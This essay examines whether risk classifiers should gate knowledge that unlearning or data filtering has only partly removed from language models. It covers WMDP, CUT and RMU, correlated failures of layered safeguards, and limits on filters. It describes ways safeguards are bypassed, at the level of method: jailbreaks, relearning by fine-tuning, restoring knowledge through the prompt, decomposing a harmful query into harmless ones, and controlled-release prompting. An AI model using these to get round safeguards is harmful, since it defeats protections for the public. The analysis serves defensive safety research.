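# Whether query-level risk predictors should gate access to partially removed knowledge in language models

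## Removal, filtering and gating: what each one does

Large language models learn some dangerous or private information from their training text, such as techniques for breaking into computers, laboratory knowledge about viruses, and details of people's lives. To keep this knowledge from users, developers can either change the model so that it no longer holds the knowledge or add a separate program that controls which questions reach the model and which answers reach users. Removal is usually incomplete, so developers also have to decide whether to use such a program to control access to what remains.

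Suppose a virology student asks a chatbot why measles spreads so much more easily than influenza. In a guarded system, an input check scores the question for risk before the model answers. An introductory question like this one should score low and go through. An output check then monitors the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway. The student notices neither check. Her next question, about the laboratory methods in a published study of viral transmission, may score higher. The outcome then depends on the risk threshold the developer set and on how the system handles questions above it. For instance, under the rules in Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), a weaker model takes over virology questions from the company's Claude Fable 5.

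The model itself may also have changed before she typed anything.

### Taking knowledge out of a model

Weight-level removal is any change to a model's training data or parameters intended to leave the model without certain knowledge. The parameters, or weights, are the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. Developers can change the data before training or the weights after it.

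Unlearning is further training of a finished model so that it no longer gives out chosen knowledge. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, developed one such method, which they called CUT. They fed the model text on the unwanted subjects and trained it so that its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while reading, moved towards those of a novice. To find the right direction they compared the activations for a prompt telling the model that it is a novice at, say, penetration testing with those for a prompt telling it that it is an expert. A further term penalised any drift on ordinary Wikipedia text. Training then minimises a sum:

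total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

Here α sets how much weight the developer puts on leaving everything else alone. The method changes only three neighbouring layers of the network.

After removal, the accuracy of Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, on hazardous biology questions fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, where blind guessing gives 25%. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, but its score on the virology part fell from 52.4% to 22.9%. Our student could therefore have received a useless answer about measles even without a gate. Removal causes its own collateral damage, which a developer cannot reverse for one user by moving a threshold.

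Pretraining data filtering means deleting documents on a chosen subject before training the model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) searched every training document for a list of biological terms. They deleted documents with two or more of the terms, about 8% of the main collection. In a milder variant, a small text classifier could restore some of the documents that the search had flagged in the data for the last phase of training. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training the model. The main drawback is that a developer who already has a finished model must train a new one to benefit.

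Neither filtering nor unlearning guarantees that the knowledge is gone. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) compares a model with a database. An administrator can delete a database record because it is stored in a definite place, but nobody can identify the parameters that hold one fact in a model. Training a new model without certain documents ensures only that those documents don't influence it, and models generalise beyond their training data. In the paper's example, an image generator trained without any copyrighted pictures of Spiderman may still produce something that looks like him. Filters also miss documents. Unlearning starts from a model that has already learned the material, so it may suppress knowledge that later training can restore. Li and colleagues found that further training on cybersecurity text restored the scores that CUT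 had lowered.

A model can also get missing knowledge from its prompt. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues answered questions about biological threats well when the prompt contained a passage with the answer, as it might if the model had a web search tool. Residual knowledge is target knowledge that someone can still draw from a model after removal. Strictly speaking, knowledge from the prompt doesn't qualify, though a user would see little difference. In what follows, a leak is an answer in which a model gives out knowledge that its developer meant to remove.

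Gating is a form of suppression, which controls a model's output but leaves its knowledge in place. Bogen and colleagues distinguish suppression from removal, and they think that using the word "unlearning" for both confuses lawmakers and engineers.

### How a gate decides

A query-level risk predictor is a program that gives each query, or each exchange, a score for how risky it is to answer. It becomes a gate when the developer adds a threshold and an action. Write q for the query, s(q) for its score and t for the threshold:

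- if s(q) < t, the model answers;
- if s(q) ≥ t, the gate acts: it refuses, abstains, holds the query for review, or reroutes it to a less capable model, which is known as a fallback.

The same score can lead to different actions. When Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, flagged queries were rerouted in Anthropic's own apps but refused when people reached the model through their own software, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI.

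The score can come from something very simple. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), on classifiers for Google's models, includes the plainest case, the linear probe. It takes the model's activations x at each of the n tokens (words or pieces of words) in a text, multiplies them by a set of learned weights w, and averages:

s = (1/n) × Σ w·x

The model computes those activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. Larger predictors are themselves language models. For example, the input classifier in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an earlier Anthropic system, was trained to predict a prompt's label as the next piece of text.

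A gate's decision has four possible outcomes. Flagging a query that should be blocked is a hit, and letting it through is a miss. Flagging a legitimate query is a false positive, and letting it through is a correct pass. Raising the threshold t reduces false positives but increases misses, and lowering it does the reverse, so reducing both requires a better score.

Developers often start by choosing a gate's flag rate, the share of all traffic that it flags, rightly or wrongly. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, set the threshold of one classifier so that it would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a collection of chats. They then hired people to attack the system to find out how much it missed. Even when the flag rate is low, almost all of the flags can be mistakes. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 of a million queries are dangerous.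 A gate that catches 90 of those and flags 0.1% of the rest has a flag rate of 0.11%, and about eleven in every twelve of the queries it flags are legitimate. The same arithmetic applies to any gate against a rare danger.

Using two predictors in sequence can reduce the harm from false positives. Cunningham and colleagues screened every exchange with a classifier that used little compute and had a low threshold. It passed suspicious exchanges, about 10% of traffic, to a more accurate classifier that used more compute, and blocked nothing itself. A false positive from the first classifier uses some extra computing time, but the user still gets an answer unless the second classifier also flags the exchange.

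Predictors also differ in what they read. An input classifier reads the query before the model answers, so it has to assess our student's question without seeing what the model will tell her. An output classifier reads only the answer and may lack the context needed to interpret it. An exchange classifier reads the query and then the answer as the model generates it, assessing each part in light of what the user asked. The first version that Cunningham and colleagues built used about 50% more computation than their older pair of separate input and output classifiers. Anthropic's billing also distinguishes requests that its safeguards block before any output from those they cut off midstream, for which the customer pays for the text produced up to that point.

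The more important difference for partly removed knowledge is what the score measures. A content classifier scores how harmful the subject or the request is, so it can give a query the same score regardless of which model will answer it. A leak predictor scores how likely a particular model is to leak on that query, so its score should change whenever the developer changes the model or the removal method.

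Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, built a predictor of the latter kind. They mapped which characters, places and events appear together in the Harry Potter books, and did the same for Wikipedia articles on US senators. They then scored each prompt on how closely connected the names in it were, and used a statistical model to estimate from those scores whether an unlearned model would still give the right fact. They propose using the predictor before unlearning begins, to decide which prompts an auditor should worry about. Using it on live traffic would require a threshold, an action for prompts that cross it, and much more evidence.

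A content classifier and a leak predictor can disagree about the same question. If removal worked on a dangerous fact, the classifier will still block questions about it, while a good leak predictor would let them through because the model can't answer them. If removal failed on a harmless neighbouring fact, the leak predictor may flag the student's question about measles because the model can still answer it. The probability of a leak doesn't measure how harmful the leak would be, so a developer who wants to block only harmful leaks needs to estimate both.

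### Who can reach the model

Whether a gate is possible depends on how people access a model. Most use it through an app or an API, an interface that lets outside software send queries to the model on the developer's machines. Some customers can also fine-tune the model by training it further on their own data. Some developers publish the weights for anyone to download.

| Who | Means of attack | What they can audit | Is there a gate? |
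|---|---|---|---|
| User with API access only | Sends queries, reads answers | The behaviour of model and gate together | Yes, the developer runs it |
| Customer who can fine-tune | Also trains the model on chosen data, which may restore removed knowledge | Behaviour before and after fine-tuning, but not the weights | Yes, if the developer keeps it around the fine-tuned model |
| Holder of downloaded weights | Changes the weights at will and runs the model privately | Everything inside the model, including its activations | None that the holder cannot leave out |

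Users and outside auditors with API access cannot easily tell whether a refusal means that the model lacks the knowledge or that the gate withheld it. Customers who fine-tune the model can undo removal, although the developer still controls the traffic. Li and colleagues suggest that the developer run unlearning again after the customer's training and before serving the model. O'Brien and colleagues call unrestricted modification the defining challenge for downloaded weights, which is why they worked on the training data.

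API access also lets a developer offer trusted access, which means looser safeguards for users whose identity and work it has checked. Li and colleagues proposed serving the unlearned model to the public and the original model to approved users such as virology researchers. O'Brien and colleagues point to another option: a filtered model can use information in its prompt, so a developer could connect it to a database of sensitive documents for trusted users only. Our student might qualify under either scheme if someone checked her credentials.

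### Measuring hazardous knowledge with WMDP

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Li and colleagues released in March 2024, is a widely used test of how much hazardous knowledge a model has. It had 4,157 multiple-choice questions with four options each: 1,520 on biosecurity, 2,225 on cybersecurity and 412 on chemistry. It cost over $200,000 to make. Because a public test cannot contain real weapons knowledge, the question writers asked about its precursors, closely related topics and components. For example, they asked about expert-level virology instead of how to make a biological weapon. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question.

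The number of questions changed in April 2024, when the team removed some cybersecurity questions that were too long and some biology questions with too little potential for misuse, according to the project notes in the Center for AI Safety's *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). The conference version by Li and colleagues has 3,668 questions. *ICCU* (2026), a study of unlearning, counts 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Scores from before and after the change are not strictly comparable. Researchers still use the benchmark, and *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) tests a new unlearning method on it with two models. One is Zephyr-7B, which Li and colleagues had used more than two years earlier. A fair amount of what researchers know about unlearning hazardous knowledge therefore comes from small, old models.

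Some evidence, limited to biology, suggests that the proxy works. Li and colleagues had set aside 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, and both before and after unlearning, the two models they tested scored about as well on these as on the public ones.

WMDP has considerable limits, several of which Li and colleagues list. A model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but one with a high score may still be unable to combine the facts into a plan. A model may have memorised answers from papers in its training data. The test also does not show whether a model would give users the information in a helpful form, and its questions stay the same while threats change. Li and colleagues warn that relying on WMDP alone could give a false sense of safety.

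O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions, with no knowledge of biology. They made two stricter versions of the test. One has 868 questions and leaves out those that other models could guess from the options alone. The other has 1,076 questions and never shows the model the options side by side. The shortcut also makes Zephyr-7B's score of 29.3% after unlearning look a little odd, because a model that had only lost its knowledge of virology could still have picked the longest answer. A score so near chance may mean that unlearning disrupted how the model handles such questions, rather than just removing knowledge.

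WMDP alone is of limited use for judging gates. It can indicate how much knowledge remains for a gate to restrict, but it cannot measure false positives because it has no questions from legitimate users in their own words. Its exam questions also look little like what a determined attacker would type.

### Four positions on the gate

Some researchers see the gate as a lasting second layer. This approach, called defence in depth, combines several imperfect safeguards so that harm requires all of them to fail. O'Brien and colleagues argue for it because filtered models can still use dangerous text in a prompt, and input classifiers are unlikely to stop every attack. However, the extra layer in their own experiments was another change to the weights, so they did not test filtered data combined with a gate. The approach depends on the layers failing on different queries.

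A gate might also replace removal. Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024), in *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*, point out that changing the outputs can be enough when users have only API access, and they show that simple prompts and filters can imitate unlearning on standard tests. They assume an "honest but curious" user, who asks directly about the forgotten subject and doesn't try to get round the safeguards. That assumption may be reasonable for someone looking up a private person's details, but it is a poor one for someone who wants a weapon. Thaker and colleagues also leave open the option of combining filters with fine-tuning.

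Alternatively, the gate could be a stopgap that restricts access to the residual knowledge until removal improves, after which the developer narrows the gate or takes it down. The nearest deployed case is Anthropic's decision to launch Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked and relax the block later, because waiting for a finer classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. However, Anthropic was waiting for a better gate, not better removal. Anyone who defends the stopgap has to explain what result would justify ending it and why a developer with a working gate would keep paying for research on removal.

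The remaining position is removal without a gate. When it announced WMDP, the Center for AI Safety wrote that unlearning takes hazardous knowledge out of a model "altogether", and that after CUT even jailbreaking, the use of prompts designed to defeat safeguards, failed to bring it back. If that holds, a gate adds no protection and only obstructs people like the student. Developers who publish their weights can gate their own service but not the copies that other people run, so for those copies removal without a gate is the only option. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced that it had reduced the hacking ability of its Kimi K3.1 Pro and planned to publish the model's weights (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). It had cut hacking data before the release (Constantin, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, 2026).

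## Theory: what a second layer can and cannot add

### The chance that both layers fail

When a gate stands in front of a model that still holds some knowledge, a hazardous query produces a dangerous answer only if the model leaks and the gate misses. The chance of both is

P(leak and miss) = P(leak) × P(miss | leak)

The joint failure rate is the model's leak rate multiplied by the gate's miss rate on the queries where the model would leak. Suppose a model leaks on 20% of hazardous queries and a gate misses 5% of them. If the two failures are independent, the gate also misses 5% of the leaks, and the joint failure rate is 20% × 5% = 1%. Without independence, the two error rates only give a range. Out of 1,000 hazardous queries, the model leaks on 200 and the gate misses 50. Between 0 and 50 queries can fall into both groups, so the joint failure rate can be anywhere from 0% to 5%.

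| Overlap | Leaks that get past the gate | Joint failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| None of the gate's misses are leaks | 0 of 200 | 0% |
| The failures are independent | 10 of 200 | 1% |
| All of the gate's misses are leaks | 50 of 200 | 5% |

In the worst case, the gate still stops three-quarters of the leaks. But removal adds no protection, because the same gate in front of an unmodified model that answers everything would also fail 5% of the time. To find out which case applies, a developer has to test the gate on the queries that the modified model still answers, rather than on hazardous queries in general.

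The two numbers can differ greatly. A perfect leak predictor would flag the 200 leaks and pass the other 800 queries. Scored as a content classifier, it would have an 80% miss rate, but nothing dangerous would reach a user. Leak predictors are attractive in theory mainly because they are designed so that their failures don't overlap with the model's.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, write the joint failure rate of two layers in terms of the correlation ρ between their failures. If the layers fail at rates p₁ and p₂ on the same inputs, then

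joint failure rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂))

With failure rates of 20% and 5%, a correlation of 0.2 raises the joint failure rate from 1% to about 2.7%. The worst case, a joint rate of 5%, occurs at a correlation of 0.46, because two layers with different failure rates can't be perfectly correlated. A correlation of 0.4, which a developer might consider moderate, is therefore close to the worst case.

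The assumption of independence matters more with each added layer. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) consider ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but once in ten if the failures are perfectly correlated, in which case nine of the techniques add nothing.

These rates also describe a single try. If each try independently succeeds 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. An attacker has a 50% chance after 69 tries. At the worst-case rate of 5%, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is more than 99%. Real tries aren't independent, so these figures can be too high or too low. Repeating a question doesn't help if the system always responds the same way, but an attacker who learns from each refusal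 should succeed more often than these figures suggest.

### Why layers fail together

Some queries are hard for every safeguard. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) cites Eckhardt and Lee's classic result from software reliability that differences in difficulty between cases are enough to make independently built programs fail together, even if they share no code.

Yang measured the effect on gates that check the actions of AI agents, such as commands to delete a database. The test set had 560 actions that a gate should block. Two language-model judges each missed 10.5% of these actions. Both judges missed the same action in 5.2% of cases, compared with about 1.1% if their errors had been independent. A layer of fixed text-matching rules missed 13.4%, but the rules and one of the judges both missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent. Two safeguards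 of different kinds therefore did much better than two of the same kind. The advantage was smaller on an outside set of cases that was hard for every layer, where the overlap between the rules' and judges' misses was about halfway between independence and complete overlap.

Yang also found that a layer's own accuracy is a poor guide to what it adds. A set of extra rules reduced the rule layer's miss rate by a fifth but added nothing to any stack of three judges, because each stack already stopped every additional action the rules caught. Similarly, improving a gate on queries that removal already handles would raise its test scores without reducing leaks.

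No attacker adapted to the gates in Yang's study. Alotaibi and Ahmed used adaptive attacks on seven safeguards around two older open models. They found that much of the overlap between safeguards came from the requests, because the unguarded model complied with some harmful requests far more easily than others. Accounting for these differences removed 71% of the correlation between safeguards on one model (excluding pairs with the one strong classifier), but only 34% on the other, which refuses more readily.

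They also attacked the assembled stack, which is a harder test than combining separate results. In separate tests, 47% of the harmful requests had got past all six safeguards other than the strong classifier, so a stack of those six should have let through 47%. It let through 57%. The estimate was too low even though it used observed failures and did not assume that the safeguards fail independently.

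Mistakes against legitimate users add up too. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that seven safeguards together refused 83% of harmless prompts, though only 60% had been refused by at least one safeguard on its own. Some of the safeguards changed the prompt or the model's instructions, which caused refusals that none of them had caused alone. A gate that only scores text wouldn't interact in this way, but removal does alter the model that a probe reads, so a developer would have to recheck any probe trained before the removal.

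Neither study paired a gate with removal. Gating and removal are very different mechanisms, which is encouraging given Yang's results, but they can still fail for the same reasons. Most obviously, if a developer uses one list of dangerous topics both to choose what to remove and to train the classifier, a topic missing from the list gets through both layers. Similarly, if both layers learned from plainly worded English text, unusual phrasing or another language may defeat both.

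*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI-run software security, cites evidence that different models make more correlated errors as they become more capable. A developer who uses one family of models to select the training data to delete, label examples for the gate and test the result may build the same blind spot into every step.

Removal can also have a single point of failure. Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, suggest that ordinary unlearning adds one shared inhibitor that suppresses all the unwanted knowledge, so disabling it for one part brings back the rest. They unlearned the material in stages to create several inhibitors. In a toy classification task with two forgotten groups, retraining on the second group restored accuracy on the first to 93% after ordinary unlearning, but only to 30% after the staged version.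 If they are right about the inhibitor, a model's leaks on different queries are also correlated, and a leak rate of 20% could suddenly rise much higher, leaving the gate with far more leaks to catch than the developer had planned for.

### When blocking is worth it

A gate that stops leaks may still do more harm than good, because it also stops people like the virology student. Ordinary expected-value reasoning gives a rule for when to block. Let

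- r be the chance that the asker means harm;
- l be the chance that a harmful asker gets the answer if the gate doesn't block;
- a be the same chance for a legitimate asker;
- H be the harm from a harmful asker getting the answer, beyond what they could have done without it;
- B be the benefit to a legitimate asker of getting it.

Letting the query through leads to an expected harm of r·l·H and an expected benefit of (1−r)·a·B. Blocking it prevents the harm and gives up the benefit, so the gate should block when

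r·l·H > (1−r)·a·B

Dividing both sides gives a threshold for the odds that the asker is harmful:

r/(1−r) > (a·B)/(l·H)

In this invented example, the harm is 10,000 times as large as the benefit, 10,000 queries fall into a sensitive category, and one asker in a thousand means harm. The table shows the threshold and the total gain from blocking the whole category, in units of B.

| Situation | l | a | Block if r exceeds about | Gain from blocking |
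|---|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 in 10,000 | 81,000 |
| Removal lowers both equally | 0.09 | 0.09 | 1 in 10,000 | 8,100 |
| Removal affects only harmful askers | 0.09 | 0.9 | 1 in 1,000 | about 0 |
| Removal affects only legitimate askers | 0.9 | 0.09 | 1 in 100,000 | 89,100 |

If removal multiplies l and a by the same factor, the factor cancels and the threshold does not change, so removal alone gives no reason to loosen a gate. But the gain from blocking shrinks by that factor, while the gate's costs for computing, staff and appeals stay the same. If those costs come to 20,000, the gate is worth running before removal but not after. The unlearning method CUT came close to this case, since it lowered Zephyr-7B's scores on both hazardous biology and ordinary virology to around chance.

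On a single query, a model that is likely to answer a harmful asker is about equally likely to answer a legitimate one. A high leak score therefore raises l and a together and doesn't change whether blocking is worthwhile, which still depends on r and H. The score does show how much is at stake in the decision. This helps a developer who pays for each flag, for example because a person reviews it, since the developer can skip queries the model can't answer and spend the money on the rest.

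The assumption that l and a fall together often fails. A legitimate user who gets a useless answer will probably give up or look elsewhere, while a determined attacker may rephrase the question, try many times or supply the missing text. l must therefore be the attacker's chance of success across all attempts. In the extreme case, attackers get back to 0.9 while legitimate users stay at 0.09, as in the last row of the table. The threshold falls tenfold, and the gain is larger than it was without any removal, because the gate now blocks hardly anything that legitimate users could have used. Weak removal therefore strengthens the case for adding a gate, but also for undoing the removal.

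Determined attackers will also try to get past the gate. If m is the chance that they succeed, blocking is worthwhile only when

r·l·(1−m)·H > (1−r)·a·B

In the last row, the gate has a positive effect until m reaches about 99%, but m has to stay below about 77% for the gate to also recover running costs of 20,000. With no removal, the benefits lost are ten times larger, and the corresponding limits are about 90% and 68%. Measured evasion rates therefore matter more than almost anything else in the rule, especially for a gate that costs a lot to run.

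H and B are hard to estimate, and people will disagree about them. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, warn against treating a cautious refusal as harmless, since blocked answers may include the warnings and remedies people need to deal with a danger. In virology, B therefore includes some chance of preventing an outbreak, which can change the rule's result when r is very small. The rule also treats a block as a complete refusal. If the gate instead reroutes to a weaker model, l and a should represent only how much the stronger model raises the chance of an answer. Blocking then harms legitimate users less but is also less effective against attackers.

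### What filters cannot guarantee

The calculations above assume that a developer could keep reducing the gate's miss rate. Several proofs limit how far it can fall, and how much these limits matter in practice depends on the proofs' assumptions.

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, begin with Rice's theorem, which states that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether that program has a given non-trivial behaviour. Language models write programs, so no filter can correctly sort all of their possible outputs into harmful and harmless code. The theorem assumes unlimited memory and programs of any length, so, as Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't strictly apply to real systems. The long struggle to detect computer viruses nonetheless suggests that the problem is hard in practice. The theorem is less relevant to a factual question about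 a biological virus, because the question isn't a program.

Their second proof covers outputs of limited length. It assumes that the model can rewrite its answer in any reversible form the user asks for, that the user can reverse it, and that the policy forbids the rewritten answer whenever it forbids the original. Any text could then be a forbidden one in another form, so a filter that has only the output, and no information about what the user can decode, must permit everything or nothing. This rules out a guarantee from an output classifier working alone. The proof does not cover classifiers that read the request and the answer together, and Glukhov and colleagues did not consider filters that read the model's internal activations. Many current gates use one of these two methods.

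Amer and colleagues show that if a model can produce any finite text, a perfect filter exists if and only if some algorithm can decide which texts break the policy. When there is no such algorithm, any filter that blocks every forbidden text also blocks infinitely many permitted ones. Those texts can still be a tiny share of what people ask for, and they stress that their result puts no minimum on the average error rate. They advise policymakers to set a tolerated error rate for a stated kind of use and a stated kind of adversary, instead of demanding that a system never produce a given output. The 5% in the joint-failure calculation is such a rate, and it means little unless the use and the adversary are also stated.

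Even if a perfect filter exists, it might be too slow to use. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model and a source of harmful prompts that no filter much faster than the model can tell apart from the innocent ones. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which are cryptographic problems that are quick to set but take a fixed amount of computing time to solve. A model can therefore have time to recover a meaning hidden in a prompt when a faster filter does not. The assumption about speed is realistic because developers usually want a filter to use much less compute than the model it protects.

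The model in the proof is less realistic. Ball and colleagues construct it for the proof and admit that it may behave in a contrived way. They have shown that a fast prompt filter can't protect some models, but not that a given commercial model is one of them. They reply that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until somebody used them, and they cite a 2016 attack on the Ethereum blockchain that took more than $60 million. Some evidence already supports them. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025), a follow-up on deployed systems, reports the same weakness in unmodified models.

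Checking the output may not solve the problem either. In another theorem, Ball and colleagues show that a model can produce harmful answers that no efficient filter can distinguish from safe ones, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. This requires harm that is very hard to recognise. The theorem could apply to a business plan with damaging consequences years later, but an expert can judge a laboratory protocol more easily. For most of the knowledge that developers now try to remove, the result on prompts seems more relevant.

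Ball and colleagues conclude that no filter outside a model's weights and architecture can make it safe. As a claim about guarantees, this follows from their theorems for the models they construct. It also supports using removal and gating together, because a prompt that gets past the filter is of little use if the model doesn't know the answer, and none of these proofs concerns what the model knows. The conclusion is weaker for activation probes, which use the model's own computation and so aren't outside filters, though no theorem shows that probes are safe.

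### Harmful answers from harmless parts

A gate that scored every query correctly could still fail, because a person can put together a harmful answer from several harmless ones. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, therefore judge safety by what the asker ends up knowing, not by whether any one answer broke the rules. If an attacker gives the correct answer to a dangerous question a probability of p₀ before talking to the model and p₁ afterwards, the leakage is

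p₁ × log(p₁/p₀)

An increase in the attacker's confidence from 10% to 90% counts for about 2.0 with natural logarithms. An increase from 0.1% to 0.9% is also ninefold but counts for only 0.02, because the attacker still doesn't know the answer.

They then ask how to keep leakage below a limit. If each answer leaks at most ε on average, k answers leak at most k·ε, plus a term for dependence between the answers. A limit of 0.01 per answer allows a total of 1 over 100 questions, even when that term is zero. To guarantee a fixed total, the developer must lower the limit per answer as the number of questions grows.

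Limiting leakage also limits what legitimate users can learn. Glukhov and colleagues analyse a simple defence that returns the model's answer with some probability and otherwise returns nothing. To reduce the leakage from 1 to 0.01 on the most revealing question, it can answer only one time in a hundred, so legitimate users lose 99% of the value on every query that the defence covers. They also prove that, under any defence that meets the leakage bound, legitimate users can get a lot from the system only if what they want to know differs enough from what the attacker wants to know. Our virology student might find such a defence far too restrictive, because her course and a weapons programme draw on some of the same facts, while an economics student would hardly notice it.

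This means that a gate that scores each query by itself cannot offer a guarantee. A gate that tracks a whole conversation or account can do better, but an attacker can spread the questions over several accounts or models. The argument also applies to removal. A model that has lost a dangerous procedure but kept the related ordinary biology can still supply the parts, and removing those too would take away knowledge that students and doctors need. Both layers can therefore fail on the same series of questions, even if their failures on single queries are independent.

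Glukhov and colleagues noted in 2023 that the attacker has to know how the parts fit together, which may be the expertise the attacker lacks. But another language model can do some of this work. In the 2024 experiments on WMDP's hazardous biology and chemistry questions, an automated attacker using harmless-looking questions extracted more information than a standard jailbreak did and triggered fewer flags.

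### Removed knowledge can return through the prompt

Removal itself has a limit, however thorough it is, because language models can learn from what is in the prompt. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a developer who removes the concept of a tiger but leaves cats, stripes and large animals, which the model needs for other purposes. A user can then describe a tiger as a big, striped cat, and the model can reason about tigers again. The same is possible even after exact unlearning, which produces a model equivalent to one that never saw the removed data.

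They conclude that developers will have to filter content even if unlearning works perfectly. This is probably the strongest theoretical argument for a permanent gate, since better removal doesn't weaken it. The argument may become stronger as models improve, because a more capable model can work out more of the missing knowledge from the same description in a prompt.

The user still has to supply some information. In the tiger example, a short description is enough because the model has all the pieces. For a long laboratory procedure full of unwritten details, the user may have to find most of the text first, and someone who already has it needs the model less. O'Brien and colleagues, for instance, used prompts with passages that already contained the answers. A model with web search may find such a passage without the user's help, so the limit matters much more for such systems. It hardly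 matters for private information, because a user who types in somebody's secret already knows it. Shumailov and colleagues leave privacy aside and consider only unlearning meant to stop a model from doing something its developer forbids.

A gate is well placed to catch this kind of failure because the removed knowledge returns in the text the gate reads. A content classifier could flag the passage even if the accompanying question looks harmless. A leak predictor that estimates only what the weights still contain would miss it, since the model lacked the knowledge until the prompt supplied it. Shumailov and colleagues add that filtering also has limits, citing the 2023 proofs. An attacker who can hide the supplied passage from the filter defeats both layers with one prompt.

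### Raising the attacker's cost

Imperfect safeguards still have value despite these results. Glukhov and colleagues made this point in a 2023 paper that proposes treating the control of model outputs as a computer security problem. Security engineers often face problems they can't fully solve, and they reduce the risk by controlling access and monitoring users.

The joint failure rate determines how much effort an attacker needs. If each independent try takes effort c and succeeds with probability p, one success takes c/p on average. An attacker needs an average of five tries against the example model that leaks on 20% of hazardous queries, or 100 if a gate is added and the failures are independent. That may deter someone who would spend only an afternoon on the problem, but it won't deter a well-funded group, and a program that sends the queries automatically can make c so small that even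 100 tries take almost no effort.

The gate helps here because, unlike removal, it leaves a record of flagged queries. In the same example, it flags 95% of the hazardous queries. If the developer suspends an account at its tenth flag, the attacker has about a 10% chance of succeeding before then, compared with 63% for 100 uninterrupted tries. With five accounts, the chance rises to about 41%, so the benefit depends on how hard it is to open new ones. Suspension also makes false positives more serious, since a researcher who asks about viruses every day could reach ten flags without doing anything wrong. Trusted access could protect her, but the developer would have to check who she is.

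The estimate of c/p assumes that every attacker starts from scratch. Once somebody publishes a prompt that works, others can use it with almost no effort until the developer responds. A developer can often correct a gate without changing the model, whereas fixing a weakness in removal may require another round of training and retesting everything else the model does. The developer can make neither correction to copies of the weights that people have already downloaded.

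## Experiments on what removal leaves behind

The calculations above used an invented figure of 20% for the share of hazardous queries on which a model leaks. The real figure depends on whether removal erases knowledge or only keeps it out of the model's answers. Most experiments on this question study unlearning, and they mostly use two kinds of method.

### Gradient ascent and representation steering

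In ordinary training, the loss for each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave the correct token. At p = 0.8 the loss is 0.22, and at p = 0.01 it is 4.6. Training calculates how each weight affects the loss, then shifts each one slightly in the direction that lowers it. Gradient ascent shifts the weights the other way on the text the developer wants forgotten, so the correct tokens become less and less likely. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) still lists gradient ascent among the most widely adopted unlearning methods.

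The loss has no upper limit, so the process has no natural end, and the damage can spread to everything else the model does. Developers therefore add a penalty that protects other outputs. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested a version known as gradient difference:

total loss = −forget loss + α × retain loss

Minimising the total raises the loss on the unwanted text and lowers it on the text to keep. With α = 0, this is plain gradient ascent. Other versions don't use the correct answers for the text to keep, and instead penalise any change from the original model's probabilities on it.

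Representation steering works on the activations inside the model. Li and colleagues replaced CUT, their first method of this kind, with representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). CUT found its direction by comparing novice and expert prompts, but RMU picks one at random. It works as follows:

1. Choose a layer, and draw a random direction u that stays fixed throughout training.
2. Run hazardous text through the model and push the activations at that layer towards c·u, where c sets how large they become.
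3. Run ordinary text through the model and penalise any difference from the activations of a frozen copy of the original.
4. Adjust the weights of that layer and the two before it, and repeat.

As with CUT, the total loss is the forget loss plus α times the retain loss. If M(t) stands for the activations of the model in training at token t, and M₀(t) for those of the frozen copy, the two parts are

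forget loss = average of ‖M(t) − c·u‖² over hazardous tokens

retain loss = average of ‖M(t) − M₀(t)‖² over ordinary tokens

Li and colleagues think that unusually large activations in an early layer are hard for later layers to process. In *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, Dang, Pham and colleagues argue from theory that the steering lowers the model's confidence in each token. In practice, an RMU model often answers a hazardous question with gibberish.

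Li and colleagues reported these accuracies, in percent, before and after RMU. Blind guessing gives 25% on all three tests.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

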